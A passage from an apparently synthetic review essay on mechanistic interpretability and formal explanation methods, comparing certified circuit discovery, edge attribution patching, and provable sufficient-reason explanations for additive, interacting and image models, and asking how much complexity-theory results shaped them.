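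Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic if a circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, and two further conditions hold. The idea is that the verifier already tries every activity a removed component can have. If that component is added to the circuit, its activity should be one of those already tried, so the circuit should still pass.

The guarantee of subset-minimality has two conditions. The first is that the patching region contains the input region, which is easy to arrange. The second, which is very demanding, is that any activities the components can have separately must also be possible together. If one neuron outputs *x* and another outputs 1 − *x*, with *x* between 0 and 1, each can output 1, but they can't both output 1 at once. Components of a trained network depend on one another in many such ways, and the paper reports no check of this condition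 for the networks tested. The guarantee is therefore best read as a theorem about an idealized case.

### Bounding the smallest circuit

Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets to find out how much larger a circuit is than the smallest faithful one. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal makes every circuit unfaithful, so every faithful circuit must contain at least one of its members. Adolfi and colleagues' necessary circuits are essentially the same. If faithfulness is monotonic, the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set, which computer scientists call a minimum hitting set.

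Suppose the blocking sets found so far are {a, b}, {b, c} and {d}. Any faithful circuit needs *d* and at least one other component, so it has at least two components. The set {b, d} contains a member of each blocking set. If the verifier certifies {b, d}, it is a smallest circuit. If not, two is still a lower bound, and finding more blocking sets may raise it.

Listing every blocking set is usually impractical, so Hadad and colleagues test only groups of up to three components. For a network of 34 neurons, that means at most 6,579 groups. The tests are independent, so many can run at the same time. Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-complete, but existing solvers can often do it quickly.

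The bound can be badly wrong without monotonicity. Removing any one of v1 to v5 from the full XOR network changes its output, so the method would count each of the five as a blocking set. It would then give a lower bound of five components for every faithful circuit, although v1 alone is a faithful circuit.

### What the experiments found

Hadad and colleagues tested their method on four small image networks. The circuits were made of neurons in the digit classifier and convolutional filters in the others. For each network, they made at least 100 circuits, each with a single greedy pass, and each circuit had to work for three test images. One version of the search checked only those images, and the other used the verifier to check a small region around each one. Both versions set removed components to 0.

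| Task | Components | Sampled circuit: average size | Sampled circuits that were robust | Certified circuit: average size | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Digits (MNIST) | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

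Each sampled circuit took less than half a second to find. The certified circuits were all robust, as they had to be, because the search removes a component only if the verifier confirms that the circuit stays robust without it. The more informative result is that the guarantee added only about one to three components.

The low figures for sampled circuits may make them look worse than they are. A greedy search keeps removing components until the next removal would exceed the tolerance, so its circuits often end up close to the limit, where a tiny change to the image can push them over. The percentages don't show how far over they go. A faster alternative would be to sample with a stricter tolerance and run the verifier once at the end. The paper doesn't report results for this alternative, so we don't know how much of the extra time was necessary.

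Sampled and certified circuits also differ more in size in other settings. For the digit classifier, Hadad and colleagues tried a standard that required the circuit to keep at least half of the network's margin between its top two answers. Sampled circuits then had 5.2 neurons on average and 73% were robust, while certified circuits had 12.0. Under the original standard, but with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.05 instead of 0.01, no sampled circuit was robust, and certified circuits needed 28.8 of the 34 neurons, or 85% of the network, which is too many to explain much about which parts matter.

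The results for patching robustness were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with fixed replacement values passed the verifier's test. On photographs, the certified circuits took about 90 minutes each to find and kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, but circuits found with fixed values were nearly as large. On digits, the certified circuits were smaller than those found with zeros (17.0 neurons against 20.0), perhaps because activities from similar images disturb the network less than zeros do.

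The binary search was used only in a separate experiment on 50 individual digits, where circuits had to meet both kinds of robustness. It was the fastest method but produced the largest circuits. The greedy search found smaller ones, some of which matched the lower bound from the blocking sets. If faithfulness was monotonic in those cases, these circuits were the smallest possible.

### What the method owes to complexity theory

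Most of the method comes from elsewhere, as the table shows.

| Ingredient | Origin |
|---|---|
| Proving a property for every input in a region | Neural network verification |
| Removing components one at a time | Earlier circuit-finding methods such as ACDC |
| Local minimality | Optimization |
| Hitting sets | Automated reasoning, and later work on explaining decisions by inputs |
| Quasi-minimality and the binary search | Adolfi and colleagues |

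Without the last row, Hadad and colleagues would have lost one of their three searches in one experiment. Their main results would not change, because they all come from the greedy search. The paper's new parts, such as the side-by-side network and the conditions for monotonicity, don't depend on the complexity of finding circuits either.

The method depended even less on the hardness theorems. Verification and the hitting-set problem are both hard in the worst case, but Hadad and colleagues built the method by using solvers for them anyway. They mention the hardness of verification to explain why some tests run out of time.

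A theorist could fairly reply that quasi-minimality is worth defining only because better circuits are hard to find. The binary search would also matter more for larger models. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 32,000 edges between its attention heads and perceptron blocks, so at 45 seconds per test, a greedy pass would take 17 days and the binary search about 11 minutes. But current verifiers are far from being able to certify circuits in GPT-2, and the binary search might return nearly the whole model. So far, the theory has given this method a useful definition and a fast search, which are both positive results, while the hardness theorems have contributed motivation at most.

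### Methods for language models

The methods researchers use on language models did not come from the theorems. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates how much the output would change if an edge carried its activity from a different, "corrupted" input. It multiplies the difference between the two activities by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activity. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the estimates for all edges.

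The estimate can be poor if the gradient changes between the normal and corrupted activities. Suppose the output equals an activity *a* up to a maximum of 1, and *a* is 3 on the normal input and 0 on the corrupted one. The replacement lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at *a* = 3 is 0, so EAP estimates no effect. EAP-IG averages the gradient over points between the two activities. The gradient is 1 for a third of the distance and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the difference of 3 gives the correct effect of 1.

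Edge pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead learns which edges to keep by attaching an adjustable number to each edge and using gradient descent to switch off as many as possible while preserving the model's behaviour. These methods rely on calculus and ordinary machine-learning techniques. ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and edge pruning had all appeared by 2024, before Adolfi and colleagues published their full set of circuit results.

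The fast methods still leave room for improvement. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) compared ACDC and EAP-IG on ten behaviours of GPT-2 by looking for the smallest circuit each could find with a faithfulness score of at least 0.9. A circuit with no edges scored 0, and a perfect match with the model's output probabilities scored 1. The table shows four of the behaviours. For EAP-IG, it gives the result from the better of two ways of scoring edges.

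| Behaviour | ACDC: edges | ACDC: runs of the model | EAP-IG: edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 84 | 4,383 | 100 |
| Indirect object identification | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 9,782 | 2,000 |
| Capital of a country | none reached 0.9 | 5,171 | 3,000 |

ACDC usually found smaller circuits, but needed thousands of runs for each behaviour. EAP-IG found good circuits with little compute when a few edges accounted for most of the behaviour, but needed far more edges when the behaviour was spread out. These results are consistent with EAP-IG's lead over ACDC in the tests by Geng and colleagues, who fixed the circuit's size and counted matching answers.

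Khadka also trained a reinforcement-learning agent to remove edges, using twelve variants of three behaviours. Without further training, the agent found reasonably faithful circuits for seven new behaviours, using about 2,500 runs for each. It chooses from edges that EAP-IG has ranked highly. The idea is new, but the circuits are not yet better, and they are generally larger than ACDC's.

Nobody knows how much smaller any of these circuits could be. A lower bound from blocking sets would help, but the method is poorly suited to GPT-2 because faithfulness there isn't monotonic, at least under ordinary patching. Shi and colleagues found that removing edges from GPT-2's circuit for indirect objects sometimes made the circuit more faithful.

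### What recent toolkits include

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library with thirteen circuit-finding algorithms, none of which certifies its circuits. Ten belong to the EAP family, including the default, EAP-IG. The other three are a method that learns which components to keep, a method that tracks how much each component contributes to the output, and ACDC.

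Neither this paper nor Khadka's cites Adolfi and colleagues or Hadad and colleagues. Two papers are a small sample, and a practical tool can benefit from a theory without citing it. But the library's design also suggests that its users have little need for the theorems, because they choose the circuit's size in advance rather than trying to find the smallest one. In most of the tests Seth and colleagues report, the circuit keeps 70% of the components, such as 371 of 528 in a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

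Some of the problems they report are ones that certified methods are designed to solve. A circuit in Gemma 2, a model with two billion parameters, scored a perfect 1.00 when the other components' activations came from a corrupted prompt, but 0.24 when those activations were set to 0. Patching robustness is meant to prevent this dependence on the replacement values. However, Hadad and colleagues certify only replacements from inputs very similar to the original, which would not cover both zeros and a different prompt.

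More faithful circuits may not be what users need, either. Seth and colleagues used ten different rankings of components, some from circuit-finding methods, to decide which 30% of the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to remove. They then measured how well the model still answered yes-or-no questions. The method that learns which components to keep preserved 98.6% of the original accuracy, but EAP-IG preserved only 57.1%. Rankings with more faithful circuits tended to preserve less accuracy (a correlation of −0.78). The test covered only one model and one task, and Seth and colleagues warn against generalizing from the figure. Still, a proof that a circuit is faithful would not have shown a user which ranking to choose.

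The binary search would be the easiest part of the theory to add to such a toolkit. Adolfi and colleagues suggested using gradients to choose the order in which components are removed, and EAP-IG already provides such a ranking. A user could set the required faithfulness, and the search would find a point in the ranking where the circuit stops meeting it. This would take about ten tests for 528 components, or 15 for GPT-2's 32,000 edges, and each test would only require running the model on the examples. The circuit might still be much larger than necessary, but its size would depend on its faithfulness rather than on a percentage fixed in advance.

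## Have the theorems led to better explanations of individual decisions?

The theory of explaining decisions by their inputs is older than the theory of circuits, so it has had more time to influence practical methods. Its main negative result is that finding the smallest sufficient reason for a neural network's decision is Sigma-2-p-complete. Researchers who still want provable or at least concise reasons have restricted the network, changed the query, trained the network to explain itself, or accepted reasons that may be larger than necessary.

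### Networks that add up their features

A neural additive model is an additive model in which a small neural network computes each feature's curve. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) find the smallest sufficient reason for such a model's decision. They let each feature outside the reason move by up to a set amount from its actual value, rather than take any value.

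Their method works because worst-case losses add up. Suppose a model with five features outputs 1 when its total is at least 0, and the total for some input is 3. Each feature has a loss, the most that freeing it can lower the total, which depends only on that feature's own curve. If the losses are 0.5, 1, 1.2, 2 and 4, freeing the first three features lowers the total by at most 2.7, so the decision is safe. Freeing any four could lower it by at least 4.7, enough to change the decision. The smallest sufficient reason is therefore the two features with losses of 2 and 4.

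The search must free the features with the smallest losses first to find the smallest reason. A greedy search that starts with the largest loss can free only the features with losses of 2 and 1, so it keeps the three with losses of 4, 1.2 and 0.5. None of these three is superfluous, so this reason is subset-minimal, but it is not the smallest.

Calculating a loss exactly means finding the lowest point of a neural network's curve, which is itself hard. But the method only needs the order of the losses. It uses a verifier to check whether a curve ever falls below a certain level, and each check halves the range in which the loss can lie. If one loss is between 0.9 and 1.1 and another is between 1.15 and 1.3, those ranges are enough to determine which feature to free first. The method can process all the curves at the same time.

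The method then uses binary search to find how many of the top-ranked features it has to hold fixed. With 30 features, this takes about five checks of the whole model. The search for quasi-minimal circuits works in much the same way. If the features were in an arbitrary order, binary search could return a reason full of unnecessary features, but the ranking ensures that it returns the smallest reason.

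The problem is "tractable" here only in a limited sense. The method reduces the number of checks, but each check can still take exponential time in the worst case. Trying every subset of the n features takes up to 2^n checks, and theorists believe that no method can solve the problem for general networks with only a polynomial number.

The table compares the method with a greedy search that first tries to free the features the model seems least sensitive to. Both used the verifier α,β-CROWN.

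| Data | Additive method: features kept | Time | Greedy search: features kept | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 36 s | 16.3 | 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 | 133 s | 3.8 | 408 s |
| Home-equity loans (HELOC) | 5.6 | 318 s | 9.5 | 250 s |

The new method was slower on the loan data. A greedy search that went through the features in their listed order was faster still, at 146 seconds, but kept 15.6 features on average.

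People usually interpret these models by sampling points on each curve and plotting them. Bassan and colleagues tested this approach by replacing every verifier check with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. Sampling took only five to seven seconds, but the verifier could confirm just 31% of the resulting reasons on the credit data and 25% on the loan data. The test may understate how well sampling can work. If samples also replaced the checks of the whole model, 1,000 points had to cover many features at once. Sampling each curve separately and adding up the losses might work much better.

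Complexity theory guided the design of this method. The ranking adapts the one that Barceló and colleagues used in their fast algorithm for perceptrons, and the paper credits them for it. So the useful theorem was a positive result about a simple class of models. The hardness theorem for general networks gave a reason to look for an architecture that keeps the helpful property of perceptrons.

### When features interact

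A purely additive model can't give a large debt more weight when income is low. Any-order additive models can, because they also include components that combine two or more features.

Ranking the features one by one no longer works for these models. Suppose the margin is 3 and one component lowers the total by 4, but only if two particular features both change. Freeing either feature alone does not lower the total, but freeing both can flip the decision.

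*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the smallest sufficient reason becomes Sigma-2-p-hard again, even if no component reads more than some constant number of features. The theorem doesn't specify how small this constant can be, but a simple example shows that pairs are enough to make checking a proposed reason hard. Consider a model with a yes-or-no feature for each node of a graph, where each edge subtracts 1 from the total if its two ends differ. No edge subtracts anything when every feature is zero. From there, the most the total can fall is the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when the nodes are split in two. Finding this number is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

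Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways around the problem. The first is to require a stricter kind of reason. For example, suppose a model has two components, one that takes the first and second features and one that takes the second and third. For the input (1,0,1), we fix the first and third features and let the second vary.

| Second feature | First component | Second component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
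| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The total is positive either way, so the two fixed features are a sufficient reason. A strongly sufficient reason must also hold even if the components use different values for the second feature. Here both components could contribute −2, for a total of −4, so the reason is not strongly sufficient.

With this stricter requirement, the losses of different components add up again. The verifier bounds each component's loss for every group of its features that might be left free. An integer-programming solver then finds the smallest set of fixed features that keeps the total loss within the margin. This set is always sufficient in the ordinary sense, but a smaller set may be too.

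The other solution is to limit which features interact. If the first feature interacts with the second, and the second with the third, the method treats all three as one group. The groups share no features, so their losses add up exactly, and the solver finds the smallest ordinary reason. However, the verifier has to go through every subset of a group, which means 16 subsets for a group of four features and about a million for a group of 20.

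The maximum group size is therefore the kind of small quantity that researchers in parameterized complexity look for. The designers set it when they build the model, so they don't have to discover it.

Refaeli and colleagues tested both solutions on nine tabular datasets, using models with pairwise interactions. The method for strongly sufficient reasons was faster than two greedy searches on eight of the nine, but found smaller reasons on only four. The method for small groups found smaller reasons on all nine, as its guarantee implies, and was faster on seven. The table compares five of its results with those of whichever greedy search kept fewer features.

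| Data | Small groups: features kept | Time | Greedy search: features kept | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans (HELOC) | 21.1% | 710 s | 55.2% | 2,991 s |
| German credit | 31.3% | 216 s | 54.8% | 1,620 s |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 19.7% | 40 s | 23.7% | 168 s |
| Income (Adult) | 19.5% | 867 s | 23.7% | 1,090 s |
| California housing | 15.7% | 50 s | 15.8% | 10 s |

Some of the advantage may come from greedy searches that didn't finish. In the tests of strongly sufficient reasons, several of the average times for greedy searches are within a minute of one hour, which suggests that many of these searches hit a time limit.

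Keeping the groups small lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points compared with models that included every pair of features, and raised it on some datasets. Higher-order interactions were harder to handle. On data about bicycle rentals, letting components use up to four features raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but the method could no longer solve every case.

In this work, a hardness theorem also seems to have influenced the design. It shows that limiting the number of features per component is not enough. Both solutions instead deal with features that several components share, which stops the losses from adding up.

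### Changing the question to suit a greedy search

Another option is to change the query instead of the model. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study which properties make a query tractable. They score each set of features, for example by the probability that the decision stays the same when those features are fixed and the others vary at random. The most important property is monotonicity, meaning that fixing another feature never lowers the score.

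For a single decision, fixing another feature can lower the score, so a greedy search can fail to find a subset-minimal reason when exceptions are allowed. Averaged over all inputs, the score is the probability that two random inputs get the same output, given that they agree on the fixed features. This average is monotonic, because fixing another feature divides the inputs into smaller groups, and the average agreement within those groups is never lower. For the three-input majority model, it is 0.5 with no features fixed, 0.625 with one, 0.75 with two and 1 with all three. A greedy search that removes features one at a time therefore always ends with a subset-minimal set. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, the search takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network.

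Two further properties make it easier to find a set of features close in size to the smallest. A score is submodular if each feature adds less when more features are already in the set, and supermodular if it adds more. The averaged score is supermodular when the features are independent, and the corresponding score for changing decisions is submodular. Known results then limit how much larger a greedy algorithm's set can be than the smallest. For single decisions, by contrast, Bassan and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within any bounded factor of the smallest, unless P = NP.

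The same ideas help explain why additive models are easy. In these models, freeing a feature has the same effect whichever other features are already free, so freeing the features with the smallest effect first gives the best answer.

The tractable query has serious drawbacks, though. It describes a model's overall behaviour, so it can't explain why the model rejected a particular applicant. It can also have trivial answers when the probabilities come from a dataset. Suppose no two applicants in the data have exactly the same income. The paper's formula compares each applicant only with applicants who have the same values for the fixed features, so if income is fixed, it compares each applicant only with themselves. Income alone then gets a perfect score, even if the model doesn't use it. Dividing incomes into bands would reduce this problem.

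These results could guide the design of future methods because they show when a greedy search is safe. So far they are mainly theorems, and the main paper includes no experiments.

### Networks trained to explain themselves

Developers can train a network to output a reason, instead of searching for one after training. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) adds a second output that gives each input feature a number between 0 and 1. The features whose number is at least 0.5 form the reason.

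During training, the network processes each example twice. The first pass produces a label and a reason. The second pass keeps the features in the reason and replaces the others with fixed values, random values, or values chosen adversarially to change the label. Training penalizes changes in the label and large reasons.

The table compares the image results of this approach with those of two heuristics, SIS and Anchors, which search for reasons after ordinary training. For each method, it gives the average share of the image that the reason includes and, in brackets, the share of test images on which an attack on the other pixels failed to change the label.

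| Images | Self-explaining network | SIS | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 1.4% (99.3%) | 2.4% (98.1%) | 9.0% (97.5%) |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 13.0% (90.4%) | 0.9% (84.6%) | 20.9% (86.5%) |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 0.5% (80.9%) | 0.2% (77.3%) | 20.3% (88.9%) |

The self-explaining network took about a ten-thousandth of a second to produce a reason for its classification of an ImageNet photograph, while the heuristics took two to four minutes. But it was 4.7 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network on ImageNet and about two points less accurate on CIFAR-10.

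This approach gives up the guarantees that a reason is the smallest and that it is sufficient. For about 19% of the ImageNet photographs, the attack changed the label while the pixels in the reason stayed fixed, so those reasons were insufficient. The other reasons withstood this attack but might not withstand a stronger one. For networks small enough to verify, a user could check each reason with a single run of a verifier, and a successful check would guarantee that the reason is sufficient.

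The comparison with the heuristics also has a weakness. Training against attacks can make a network more robust, so that it needs fewer fixed pixels to keep its label. If no attack can change the label, even a reason with no pixels passes the test. The heuristics explained networks without this training, so some of the self-explaining network's advantage may come from its robustness rather than from better explanations. Running the heuristics on the self-explaining network would show how much.

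The results on text are less impressive. When random words replaced those outside the reason, the network's reasons contained 50% of the words in film reviews and 54% in a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In an experiment on digits, Bassan and colleagues found that reasons settle at 50% of the input when the penalty for size is close to zero, because the explanation output then barely changes from its random starting point. The text networks may therefore have learned little about which words matter.

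The hardness theorems motivated this work but did not shape the method. The paper proves some new ones, including that finding the smallest reason is NP-complete even when the other features take known, fixed values, so that one run of the network is enough to check a reason. However, the training procedure combines standard penalties and does not depend on any of these theorems.

### Settling for what a quick check can prove

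Developers often need to explain an existing network, and they usually settle for a subset-minimal reason. VeriX+, described by Min Wu and colleagues in 2024, goes through an image's pixels in a chosen order and uses an exact verifier to test whether whole batches can vary without changing the network's decision. If a batch fails the test, VeriX+ splits it in half and tries again.

In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) accept a weaker form of minimality to save time. Their method replaces the exact verifier with quick bounds on the network's outputs. For each wrong label, these give a linear upper bound on how far that label's score can rise relative to the right one's. Freeing a pixel uses up a known part of the margin between the two labels, and the parts add up as they do in an additive model.

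With only two possible labels, a method can free as many pixels as the bounds allow by starting with those that can reduce the margin least. With ten labels there are nine margins, and a pixel that has little effect on one may greatly reduce another. Choosing the best set of pixels to free is then an NP-hard version of the knapsack problem. FAME uses a fast heuristic, which in one round of freeing kept at most about nine more pixels fixed on average than an exact solver did.

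The bounds get looser as more pixels vary. FAME therefore starts by assuming that only a limited number change at once, frees a batch, and recalculates the bounds. It stops when it can't use the bounds to justify freeing another pixel. An exact verifier might still be able to free more, so the reason is always sufficient but may contain superfluous pixels. A user can run VeriX+ on the result to remove them.

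| Network | VeriX+: pixels kept | Time | FAME: pixels kept | Time | FAME, then VeriX+: pixels kept | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 14 s | 225 | 9 s | 224 | 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 s | 122 | 6 s | 114 | 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 s | 333 | 5 s | 333 | 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 s | 322 | 7 s | 322 | 138 s |

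FAME alone was faster on all four networks and kept fewer pixels on three. The exception was the fully connected network for traffic signs, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe FAME's reasons as consistently smaller. On that network, a single round of freeing kept 243 pixels, far fewer than the repeated version that was meant to improve on it.

FAME usually finds smaller reasons despite its weaker guarantee. This is possible because a subset-minimal reason can be much larger than necessary if the search frees features in a bad order, as in the example with five losses. The final run of VeriX+ removed fewer than nine pixels on average from FAME's reasons, so the weaker guarantee made little difference to their size on these networks.

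FAME takes its main ideas from neural network verification. One motivation given in the paper is that exact reasoning takes a lot of computation. The paper doesn't cite Barceló and colleagues, though, and its authors could have designed the method without knowing the problem's exact complexity class.

### Larger networks and outside users

FAME also reports formal explanations for a small residual network for CIFAR-10 photographs, and describes them as probably the first for a network of that type. The network is still tiny compared with a language model.

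Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues in Lugano tested the limits of earlier tools in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026). They trained fully connected networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons each. VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, did much worse on images than on medical data with 13 or 15 features, because it is sensitive to the number of features. They could get VeriX+ to run only on simpler benchmarks with shallow networks.

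Kolárik and colleagues use a logical solver to prove that the network gives a particular input its label, then extract from the proof a more general condition under which the label stays the same. This avoids searching through the features. Encoding the whole network directly worked only for shallow networks. The solver was much faster when the method fixed many hidden neurons as active or inactive, matching their states on the original input. The resulting explanation includes the conditions that keep those neurons in those states, so it is still correct.

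This method handled deeper networks, although some versions ran out of time on deep image classifiers. Its explanations can also describe relationships between features, such as a limit on the sum of two measurements. But they can take up megabytes, and people need other tools to visualize them. Provably correct explanations of that size are still open to the complaint that complexity theory ignores human understanding.

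There is little evidence that anyone outside the theorists' circle uses these methods. The paper on feature interactions builds directly on the one about additive models, but the two papers share three authors. IBM Research helped develop the self-explaining networks and has published the code. Refaeli and colleagues cite a later paper that applies these networks to business processes, but Bassan, Eliav and Gur are among that paper's authors too.

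FAME has the clearest link to industry, since two of its authors work at Airbus, but its published tests use standard image datasets, not aircraft systems. The Lugano group compared its own method with VeriX and VeriX+. The group works on provable explanations but cites neither Barceló and colleagues nor Adolfi and colleagues.
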